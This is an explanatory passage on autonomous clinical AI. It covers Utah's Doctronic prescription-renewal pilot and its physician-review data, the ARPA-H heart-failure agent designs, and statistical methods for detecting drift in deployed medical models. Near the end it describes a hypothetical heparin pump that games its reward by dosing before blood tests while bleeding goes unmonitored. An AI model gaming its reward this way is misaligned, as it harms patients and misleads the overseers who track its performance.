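Doctronic, a US company with a medical chatbot and a telehealth service, has a system that itself decides whether to renew a prescription and can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Normally only licensed professionals may do this, so the company needed Utah to agree not to enforce some of its licensing rules. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, with one possible extension, and either party can end it at any time.

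Suppose a man's prescription for lisinopril, which he takes for high blood pressure, has run out. He opens an account, proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a national network of dispensing records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks whether the drug is working, what else he takes, whether he has side effects or allergies, and whether his health has changed or he has had the usual blood tests. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines, then either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers him to a physician. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can send it back to one of Doctronic's physicians.

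The system may not start a drug or change a dose. Its list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances and injections but is still broad, and includes antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

Physician review is meant to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

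The agreement counts them that way, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes advance review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so the article's version would require at least 2,250 advance reviews.

### What the company claims and what the state has published

Doctronic's application relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of them, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. These figures are weak evidence of how well it handles renewals, which involve different decisions. One of the company's founders told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review, but nothing published so far supports so strong a claim.

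The state's own update, about three months after the launch, was more restrained. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that physicians were still authorising every request. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

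TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results for the first five months as percentages. The table converts them to counts per 1,000 requests.

| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, where the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Refer to a physician (280) | 193 | 87, where the physician thought the referral overcautious |

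The 65 cases matter most because, if the software had been acting alone, about one request in fifteen would have gone to a pharmacy even though a physician wanted to know more first. Some of those patients might have been safe, but the table doesn't show how many. The 87 unnecessary referrals caused delay and inconvenience, and the state said it was in no hurry to reduce them.

Under the agreement, Doctronic reports its agreement rates to the state every month, so the state's percentages probably came from the company too. An independent check started only later. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October 2026. Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, at most about a quarter. Ten volunteer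 clinicians were reviewing the company's results for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians who reviewed the case disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

Doctronic publicly claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. The 13 flagged cases make the second claim less reassuring, though they don't refute it, since a risky renewal may injure nobody. Doctronic has to report the harm it becomes aware of, but a patient who has a bad reaction three weeks later may call his own doctor instead of Doctronic.

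The completed renewals are also hard to reconcile with the earlier results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases over five months but completed no more than 26% of requests over nine months. Patients may have abandoned requests, or the two counts may start from different points. A physician may also have seen a renewal before it was "completed by the AI". In July, AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. A service widely described as autonomous therefore needed physicians to approve its advice for at least its first six months.

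### The medical board's objection

Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told AP that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven members of the licensing board asked the state to stop the pilot in a letter, which AP dates to March and TechTarget to April. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. The board that oversaw the pilot consisted of five AI specialists, none of them doctors.

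The state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation and that the software could not prescribe controlled drugs or alter treatment. That was a fair description of the first phase, but it did not address the objection to the later phases, when a physician would see a renewal only after the patient had the drug, or not at all.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) took the objection more seriously. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show that his kidneys have deteriorated, that his blood pressure is now too low, or that a specialist told him last week to stop taking one. The memo concedes that this information matters most in chronic disease, which is where the pilot operates. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on the same problem: "Rules cannot escalate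 on data the system does not see."

The memo argues in its defence that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors approve queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records. The memo therefore recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full record or take a free telehealth appointment. Doctronic would ask patients who decline for a reason, but still renew their drugs. Requiring patients to do one or the other would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

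The comparison with ordinary practice is reasonable, since some patients would otherwise go without the drug. The memo's other argument is weaker. It says full records would add little because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that Nonalgorithmic names as needing blood tests. It also includes the blood-pressure drug chlorthalidone and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which the memo itself proposes laboratory checks.

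The office also proposed taking flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, off the list. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, it wanted the chatbot to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and to send the case to a physician if the patient answered yes to any of these. It asked Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that said the company could not be held liable for malpractice. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme and dropped two drugs.

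### A first prescription without a prescriber

Utah announced three more pilots on 5 October 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one from August AI, which will also renew prescriptions, and one from Expect Fitness, which drafts pelvic-floor exercise plans. August AI screens patients for drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's first list has about 148 drugs ranked by risk, and that outside evaluators will assess the new products.

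Nolla Health's pilot goes further in one respect, because its software chooses a treatment for patients who have no prescription yet. The patient scans their face with a phone and enters a medical history. The software then rates the acne and selects one of eight drugs, all applied to the skin. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' within about a week afterward, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

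Nolla's decision is harder than a renewal, but a mistake usually means red or peeling skin. Continuing a drug, as Doctronic does, is usually an easier decision, but it can cause serious harm if the patient's kidneys are failing. Nolla also met with the licensing board before it was approved, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

### ADVOCATE and heart failure

The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research, is paying for a more ambitious kind of agent. Its *ADVOCATE* programme is meant to produce agents that independently change patients' medicines, appointments, diet and exercise. Doctronic's system, by contrast, may never change a dose. ADVOCATE's first patients will be people with heart failure, who often need several small dose adjustments between visits, and nearly half of US counties have no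 cardiologist.

ARPA-H announced the awards on 9 September 2026. The four-year programme has $62.7 million in funding, including up to $33.7 million in the first year. The forecast savings of $28 billion a year depend on the programme's success. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that the three teams building clinical agents must submit an application package for FDA authorisation within 24 months. Stanford University is building a separate system to supervise the agents.

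| Team | Design of the clinical agent |
|---|---|
| Atman Health | A decision engine based on published evidence, with language models for the spoken conversation |
| Tempus AI | An extension of its patient app, Olivia, which will monitor continuously and analyse meaningful changes in more depth |
| Updoc | A conversational agent whose proposed actions must pass rules written by clinicians |

Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, plans to run the agents in shadow mode and then in randomised trials under everyday conditions. Those trials could provide the comparison group and patient outcome data that the Utah pilot lacks. No results exist yet.

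### Why the rules came back

Atman's design divides the work according to what each kind of software does well. A language model can turn rambling speech or a scanned letter into an orderly record. MYCIN's users had to enter this information by hand, answering dozens of questions. But a language model may phrase or judge the same case differently each time, and it can state something false fluently. A rule engine is consistent, and a cardiologist can check its rules and have them edited quickly.

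For example, a woman on spironolactone, a heart-failure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, might tell the agent by phone that she feels breathless. The language model records the symptom and finds her latest potassium result, 5.3. The engine has a rule against raising the dose when potassium is above 5.0, so it leaves the dose unchanged and alerts her care team. The conversation cannot change that rule, even if she argues persuasively for a higher dose.

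The language model can still change the input, though. If it picks up an older result of 4.3, the engine will follow its rule correctly and approve the higher dose. The amiodarone reminder failed in much the same way, with sound logic and a wrong entry. Tests of such an agent therefore have to cover the step from conversation to record, which an inspection of the rules would miss.

In Updoc, the agent proposes an action, and the software carries it out only if it fits an approved protocol. This gives the language model more freedom than in Atman's design, while still blocking doses that the protocol forbids. But the rules check only proposed actions, so they miss a patient who needs a higher dose if the agent never proposes one. A rule engine that reviews every patient on a schedule could catch that omission.

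### Autonomy without learning from outcomes

Challen and colleagues expected later systems to pursue a reward, keep learning and act alone. Language-model agents that act alone are now reaching patients, but there is little sign that they pursue a reward or keep learning.

| System | Does it act without prior approval? | Does it learn from patients' results in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Yes, every few minutes | Some pumps adapt a few settings to the wearer |
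| AI Consult | No | Korom and colleagues report no such learning |
| Doctronic | Planned after the first review phase | The company proposed it, but has published no evidence that it happens |
| August AI and Nolla | Planned after the first review phase | Their public descriptions mention none |
| ADVOCATE agents | This is the goal | Not established, as the agents are still in development |

Doctronic is the company to watch because its proposal to the state includes "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The agreement does not specify whether this means annual retraining, a system that updates itself, or something in between. The feedback loops would also need outcome data that the company mostly lacks, because its patients get their blood tests and emergency care elsewhere. Atman's agent will adapt its questions to the patient's answers during a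 conversation, but that differs from learning from what happened to earlier patients.

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train language models before release, with rewards such as people's ratings of the answers. These rewards rarely include a patient's later health. Utah judges Doctronic mainly by how often physicians agree with it. Challen and colleagues expected early classifiers to be tested this way and later systems to be tested on patients' outcomes.

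## Detecting when a deployed model gets worse

Utah can learn within days whether physicians agreed with Doctronic's software, but it may take months to learn whether a renewed drug harmed a patient. Anyone who monitors a deployed model has the same difficulty, because the quickest signals are the least informative about patients' health. In 2024, only 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI systems after introducing them, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, and most of the hospitals that did had no continuous check for drift.

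| Signal | Available | Can catch | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds: missing inputs, delays, number of runs | At once | A changed code, a broken connection | Complete data whose meaning has changed |
| Distribution of inputs and scores | Within days | New equipment, different patients, new testing habits | A change in risk among patients who look the same in the data |
| Clinicians' responses: overrides, acceptance, time to act | Within weeks | Alerts that staff no longer find useful, growing reliance on the software | Mistakes that clinicians and the model both make |
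| Patients' outcomes | After days to months | Wrong risks, poor ranking | Harm that occurs before the results arrive, and errors that treatment hides |

Okunola's *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes the same dilemma. Indirect signals may miss drift that matters to patients, but direct monitoring needs outcome data that a hospital may not have.

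### When the data stop arriving

The simplest check is to count how often a system runs. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week, mostly to outline organs or improve images, and a person reviews their output. Before Mayo began systematic monitoring in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. Now automated alerts report technical failures daily, staff check trends weekly, and the team reviews each algorithm once a year.

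The weekly counts for two algorithms fell to zero. One, which maps nerve tracts on brain scans, had stopped because someone changed the text description that the routing software looked for. Staff ran it by hand until they had corrected the routing rule. The other, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy, had stopped receiving images because of a change to the hospital's computer systems. Its users already had an alternative, so Mayo withdrew it.

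The changed description resembles the changed drug code that disabled the amiodarone reminder for 39 months. A weekly count of runs exposes this kind of fault quickly when the runs stop altogether, but it would have been less useful for the amiodarone reminder, which declined slowly.

A third problem took longer to solve. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept failing, and specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised their median time from 19 minutes to 44. The reported failures seemed unrelated, and the running average failure rate stayed below 5% while the monthly rate climbed through much of 2024. At the annual review, the team found that many failures involved new photon-counting CT scanners. The cause was very large images and very thin slices rather than the scanners themselves, since the algorithm worked on some of their images. The team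 stopped sending such images to the algorithm and began to develop a new model.

These cases show that routine counts can reveal real faults, but Cook and colleagues describe one hospital system's experience and do not estimate how many faults the monitoring missed. Run counts are also a poor measure of use, because an algorithm can process an image that nobody looks at. Direct measures of use can mislead too, as when a sudden peak in one algorithm's use came from a new user clicking on the wrong results.

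### Comparing new data with old

If the data still arrive, the next check is whether they look like the data from before release. One common measure is the population stability index,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of patients in category $i$ in the old data and $q_i$ is the share now. It is 0 when nothing has changed. Suppose 60% of emergency patients used to have no lactate result, 25% had a normal one and 15% had a raised one. The hospital starts to test more people on arrival, and the shares become 40%, 42% and 18%. The index is 0.081 + 0.088 + 0.005, or about 0.17.

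*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes an investigation when the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining when it exceeds 0.2. An investigation makes sense because the index cannot distinguish sicker patients from a change in how clinicians order tests.

For a continuous measurement such as age or slice thickness, Mayo uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, among others. It finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

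$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{old}}(x)-F_{\text{new}}(x)\right|$$

If 50% of patients used to be under 65 and 42% are now, $D$ is at least 0.08. Whether that is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of patients. To be significant, the gap has to reach about 19 percentage points with 100 patients in each period, but only 0.6 points with 100,000 in each, although a change that small would rarely affect care. A large hospital therefore needs a threshold for the size of the change as well as a significance test.

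Input tests can also point to the wrong remedy. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to estimate their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the positive predictive value among the highest-scoring tenth fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288.

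Nineteen inputs had shifted, including office visits, telehealth use and hospital stays, mostly during the COVID-19 pandemic. But when the researchers retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift, its performance drifted just as much. The outcome also became rarer, which explains most of the fall in positive predictive value. It dropped from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the score still identified about 48% of those affected. That drop alone would have lowered the positive predictive value to about 14.4%.

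Monitoring images requires a method that considers many features together. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that monitors chest X-ray software at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. The platform is federated, meaning that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The researchers ran past X-rays through two commercial AI products, and the results reached the platform's dashboard in 20 seconds on average. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

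For each image, the platform calculated Hotelling's statistic,

$$T^2=(x-\bar x)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x)$$

where $x$ holds the image's features, $\bar x$ is their average and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. An image can score highly because of an unusual combination even if each feature is ordinary. At the first site, 78 of 898 X-rays exceeded the limit. Most of these had a real quality problem, such as poor positioning, or showed an implant.

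The 78 images over the limit are not evidence of drift, because the researchers set the limit from the same images, at a level that slightly under a tenth of them would exceed. They also deliberately included images with artefacts. The scores were still useful, because unusual ones often led staff to problems they could fix. The study does not show how many similar problems the method missed among the other 820 images.

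### What clinicians' responses reveal

FAMOS also tracked how often readers accepted the software's findings. Four readers at each site assessed 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. At the first site, where most readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, agreement with the software did not rise. At the second, doctors in specialist training did the work alongside their clinical duties, and the fitted agreement rate rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

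That pattern could be automation complacency, or the doctors could have learned that the software was usually right. Nobody had established the correct findings, so the study does not show which explanation is right. No reader changed enough to cross the limits on their own chart, and eight readers are too few to attribute the difference between sites to experience or workload.

A rise in either agreement or overrides is a reason to look more closely, though neither shows whether the model is right. At Mayo, overrides rose when the isolation alert no longer suited its users.

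### Comparing predicted risks with outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the most direct check divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted:

$$\frac{O}{E}=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had the event and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the predicted risk. If the model predicts 30 cases of sepsis and 24 occur, the ratio of observed to predicted cases is 0.8 and the model overestimates risk by a quarter.

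A ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel out, so analysts also calculate the calibration slope, $b$, by fitting

$$\ln\frac{P(y_i=1)}{1-P(y_i=1)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

If the predicted risks are right, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. A slope $b$ below 1 usually means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. With $a=0$ and $b=0.71$, for example, a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 73%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 11%. The ranking of patients is unchanged, so the AUROC would not show the error.

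*Validation is not enough* followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds in that time. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Each cell in the table gives the values before release, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
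| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| 30-day outcome from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the ward and sepsis systems, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months while the AUROC barely moved, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the decline late. The scan system's AUROC, however, fell early and ended further below its starting point than any other system's. Hospitals therefore need to check both calibration and AUROC.

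Staff knew within one to three days whether a ward patient had gone to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis in the clinics took two to eight weeks. Missing inputs were visible immediately and were associated with worse calibration in all four systems. In the ward system, a rise of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a calibration slope 0.42 standard deviations lower. The corresponding figure for overrides and acknowledgements was 0.07, which could be chance, so clinicians' responses were a poor warning of worsening calibration.

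The study has a single author, covers one organisation and does not identify the systems, so the size of the decline may differ elsewhere. It also measured the models' performance, not patients' health.

### A control chart, week by week

A monthly ratio goes up and down by chance. If staff react to every bad month they will chase noise, and if they wait for an obvious failure they may wait too long. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small differences until they are too large to be a likely result of chance. One version is

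$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{O_t-E_t}{\sqrt{V_t}}-k\right)$$

where $O_t$ is the number of events in week $t$ and $E_t$ is the number predicted. $V_t=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance to expect if the predicted risks are right. The allowance $k$, here 0.5, lets the chart ignore small differences. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$.

In this invented series, a model predicts 25 cases every week, with a standard deviation of about 5. From week 3, more patients fall ill than it predicts.

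| Week | Cases | Difference in standard deviations | $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 31 | +1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 30 | +1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 33 | +1.6 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 29 | +0.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 34 | +1.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 32 | +1.4 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 30 | +1.0 | 5.3 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm goes off in week 8. A rule applied to each week separately that required a difference of two standard deviations, or 35 cases, would never have raised an alarm.

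The threshold determines the hospital's balance between false alarms and delayed detection. The averages below assume that weekly differences are independent and normally distributed.

| Threshold | Alarm in this series | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay if cases rise by 5 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Week 7 | 118 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 4 | Week 8 | 335 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5 | Week 9 | 931 weeks | 10 weeks |

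Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 delays detection by four weeks but makes false alarms about one-eighth as frequent. Waiting to learn the outcomes adds to this delay, and for the veterans' score it would add 90 days. The chart detects only an excess of cases, so a hospital needs a second chart, with the sign reversed, to detect overestimated risk.

FAMOS used a related chart that does not need outcomes. It asks whether the software reports a finding, such as a mass, more often than expected for patients of that age and sex. Each X-ray adds

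$$W_t=y_t\ln R-\ln(1-p_t+Rp_t)$$

to the total, where $y_t$ is 1 if the software reports the finding, $p_t$ is the expected probability, and $R$ is the change in odds that the chart looks for. With $R=2$ and an expected probability of 20%, a positive report adds 0.51 and a negative one subtracts 0.18. Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 series without drift for each finding and set the limit so that about 5% would give a false alarm.

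Most findings stayed stable. The charts signalled three changes for one product and one for the other. Some of these could be false alarms, because the researchers ran many charts without adjusting for the number. With 40 independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be two false alarms on average. Even when a change is real, its cause can be unclear, since a product might report more masses because it had become worse or because more patients had masses.

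These results come only from the first site because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract the second site's data too late. An investigation that begins months after a problem would also find the raw data deleted, so hospitals need to decide beforehand how long to keep monitoring data.

### Small groups of patients

An overall chart can miss a problem that affects only some patients. Suppose a model predicts 20 cases in a large group and 5 in a small one, but 18 occur in the large group and 7 in the small one. The overall ratio of observed to predicted cases is 1, although the model considerably underestimates the small group's risk.

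A separate chart for each group is the obvious remedy, but it can be very slow to detect a change. If a group contributes 5% of the cases in the weekly series, the model predicts only 1.25 cases a week for it, so it takes 20 weeks to reach the 25 predicted cases behind each point on the original chart. An average delay of eight points then becomes more than three years. Even when 5 cases occur and the model predicted 5, the result is hard to interpret, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted cases runs from about 0.3 to 2.3.

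A hospital can look for larger changes instead. With one point plotted every four weeks, the chart would detect a doubling of cases in the small group in about three months. Hospitals can also pool figures for the same model, which the federated design makes easier because patients' data stay at each hospital. Pooling works only if the fault is common to all the hospitals. If just one changes a laboratory code, the other hospitals' figures will make the resulting fault harder to detect.

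More charts also bring more false alarms. At a threshold of 4, a hospital with 20 independent charts would have a false alarm about every 17 weeks. It therefore makes sense to decide beforehand which groups to chart, choosing those where a failure is most plausible or would be most harmful, and to review individual cases in groups too small for a chart.

### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

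Outcomes are the best evidence of accuracy only if the model has not changed them. Suppose an alarm flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would go into septic shock without early treatment. Staff respond and prevent 20 of these cases. The records then contain 10 cases among the 100 flagged patients, so the alarm's positive predictive value appears to be 10% when it was 30%.

Later the alarm deteriorates, and only 15 of every 100 flagged patients would go into shock without intervention. Staff have also stopped responding to the alarm, so all 15 do. The measured value has risen from 10% to 15%, although the alarm is half as good as before.

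The same effect may explain part of the decline in the four-system study. If staff successfully treat patients with high predicted risks, fewer of them have the event than the model predicted, and the calibration slope falls. The slope fell furthest for the ward and sepsis systems, which prompted staff to act. Those systems also had the largest increases in missing inputs, and the study did not model how predictions changed care, so its results cannot separate the effect of treatment from that of missing inputs.

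One remedy is to check the model only on patients who did not get the extra treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the model's AUROC or error rate on them does not represent its performance on all patients. But the hospital can compare untreated patients with the same predicted risk.

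This comparison is valid if, among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded factors, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. Even if that assumption fails, the comparison can detect changes as long as the bias stays constant. For example, patients with a true average risk of 20% might have an outcome rate of only 15% among the untreated, because doctors treat those who look worse. If the untreated rate later rises to 20% and the gap is still 5 points, the true risk has risen to 25%. If doctors have also changed whom they treat, this calculation is wrong. In a simulation where risk and treatment decisions changed at the same time, the chart's power to detect the problem fell by 30%.

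Doctors' trust in the model makes changes harder to detect. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. That left few untreated high-risk patients in the monitoring data, so the chart took much longer to detect a change concentrated among them.

Analysts can instead give untreated patients extra weight to stand in for similar patients who got treatment. A few patients can then dominate the result, as in off-policy evaluation of sepsis policies. Feng and colleagues add that doctors' trust changes over time, which makes the right weights hard to estimate. These methods harm nobody, but they depend on assumptions that the hospital cannot fully check.

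The choice of what to monitor matters too. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared six procedures in simulations and found that some worked better than others. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a method designed to detect whether the model or something else caused a change in the data. It also notes that monitoring based on causal reasoning works only if the model's effect can be identified from the data.

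Withholding some alerts at random avoids most of these assumptions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a group of patients whose care the score does not guide, with a pre-eclampsia score as the example. Developers can then update the model on outcomes it did not influence. A larger group makes the next version more accurate but leaves more patients without the score. The paper proves that, with the best group size, the total cost can grow in proportion to $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$, so a population eight times as large would have four times the cost.

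The septic-shock example shows the harm to individuals more clearly. Suppose the alarm flags 2,000 patients a year and the hospital withholds 5% of the alerts at random. About 30 of those 100 patients go into shock, so the alarm is still right about 30% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 21% to 39%. But if staff do not spot these patients by other means, 20 of the 30 would have avoided shock with an alert.

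Few hospitals could justify that for an alarm known to work so well. The case for withholding alerts is stronger when nobody knows whether an alarm helps, or for patients close to the threshold, whose benefit is least certain. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) says that withholding scores must not expose patients to unacceptable risk and must respect autonomy and justice. It also argues that if a hospital does not record what staff did in response to a score, held-out patients may be the only workable basis for updating the model. Without them, the hospital must keep an ageing model or retrain on distorted outcomes.

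Process measures, such as how many alarms staff answer and how long antibiotics take to arrive, cost less and do not require any patient to go without an alert. Preventing a case of shock does not distort them. They show whether the alarm changes care, but not whether the change helps, since antibiotics could arrive faster for patients who do not need them. If an alarm has good trial evidence, process measures plus a check on untreated patients are reasonable for routine monitoring. Without such evidence, a randomised comparison is worth the expense if the risk to patients is acceptable.

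### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on what caused it. If a laboratory feed has broken, retraining would build the fault into the next version. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as an option after the cause has been investigated, not as an automatic reaction to every shift. This is safer than retraining whenever the stability index passes 0.2. In the veterans' data, input shifts during the pandemic were a poor indicator of the problem.

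Several reviews propose responses that become more drastic as the risk increases. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* proposes first adjusting the intercept and slope of the predicted risks, then partly or fully retraining the model only if necessary. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also includes restricting the model's use and withdrawing it.

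| What the investigation finds | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| A broken feed or changed code | Repair it, and show no score in the meantime |
| Wrong risks but good ranking | Recalibrate |
| Poor ranking although the data are sound | Retrain, then test before release |
| Failure in one group or on one type of scanner | Restrict the model to patients or images for which it works |
| A new version that does worse than the old one | Restore the old version |
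| Likely harm, or no remaining use | Suspend or withdraw the model |

Mayo's cases fit this scheme. Mayo repaired the routing for one algorithm, restricted the images for another and withdrew a third. If patients might be at risk, a hospital should suspend the algorithm before the full investigation, since finding the cause can take months.

Hospitals should set the criteria before release, because staff can easily explain away an alarm about a system they already rely on. Al-Horani and Tadesse suggest a review when the AUROC falls by more than 5%, the calibration slope deviates by more than 20%, or the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted risks) rises by more than 15%. Yellow, orange and red alerts then lead to investigation, recalibration or a return to the previous version. Al-Horani and Tadesse have not tested these limits, and they advise each institution to adjust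 them.

The four-system study gives a rough test of the limits for the AUROC and the slope, if they are read as relative changes. Judging by each system's average for the first six months, neither limit would have triggered a review. After that, the slope would have triggered a review of the ward and sepsis systems, and the AUROC a review of the sepsis and scan systems. The diagnostic system would never have reached either limit. A hospital that considers the ward system's early loss of calibration dangerous would need a tighter limit and have to accept more false alarms.

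### When the system keeps learning

Staff can compare a locked model's performance this month with its results before release. This comparison is harder to interpret for a continuously learning system, because this month's predictions may come from several versions and a shift in scores could be either a fault or the adaptation its developers wanted.

One solution is to monitor a requirement that should hold for every version of the model. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues suggest requiring that predicted risks match outcomes, while allowing the model's ability to rank patients to improve. In simulations where the patients did not change, they set the chart to a false alarm rate of 10%. A continually retrained logistic regression set off alarms at close to that rate. Retrained boosted trees did so 19% of the time because recalibration did not keep their risks accurate throughout, so the extra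 alarms reflected a real but small fault in the model.

Retraining a model can also make its decline harder to detect. After a large change in the simulated patients, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients, because the model partly corrected itself but not fast enough. After a small change, the alarm went off less than half the time, often because the model had recovered first, but patients treated before the recovery still got wrong predictions. The contrast was similar in real data on nausea and vomiting after surgery, where a locked risk calculator set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic while a continually retrained one stayed well calibrated.

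The data used to update the model must stay separate from the data used to check it. Otherwise, a version that has adapted to chance patterns in a group of patients is judged partly on those same patients. Splitting the data leaves fewer patients for each purpose, which is a serious problem in small groups. The hospital also has to record which version of the model made each prediction, or nobody can connect a run of errors with the update that caused it.

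A fixed set of old cases is useful for finding abilities that the system lost in an update, but it cannot show how well the system works for today's patients. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about software that judges other systems' output, and recommends that clinicians also review fresh cases. Another option is to keep the last approved version running in shadow mode. If both versions get worse on the same patients, the patients or the data have probably changed. If only the live version gets worse, the update is the likely cause.

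A system that learns a treatment policy is harder still to check, because it may recommend a dose without predicting a risk that staff can compare with outcomes. Its reward is a poor substitute for that prediction. The imagined heparin pump would get more reward by giving pulses before each blood test, so a chart of its reward would show steady improvement. Staff would have to monitor an outcome the reward leaves out, such as bleeding, and compare its rate with the rate under ordinary dosing. Serious bleeding is rare, so detecting an increase could take months, while the pump might change its policy every night.

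## Human review, audits and supervising software

A control chart shows a fault only after it has affected many patients. A clinician who checks every recommendation could stop an error before it reaches any patient. Many of the systems described so far depend on that check, but few researchers have measured how well it works.

### Why people stop checking

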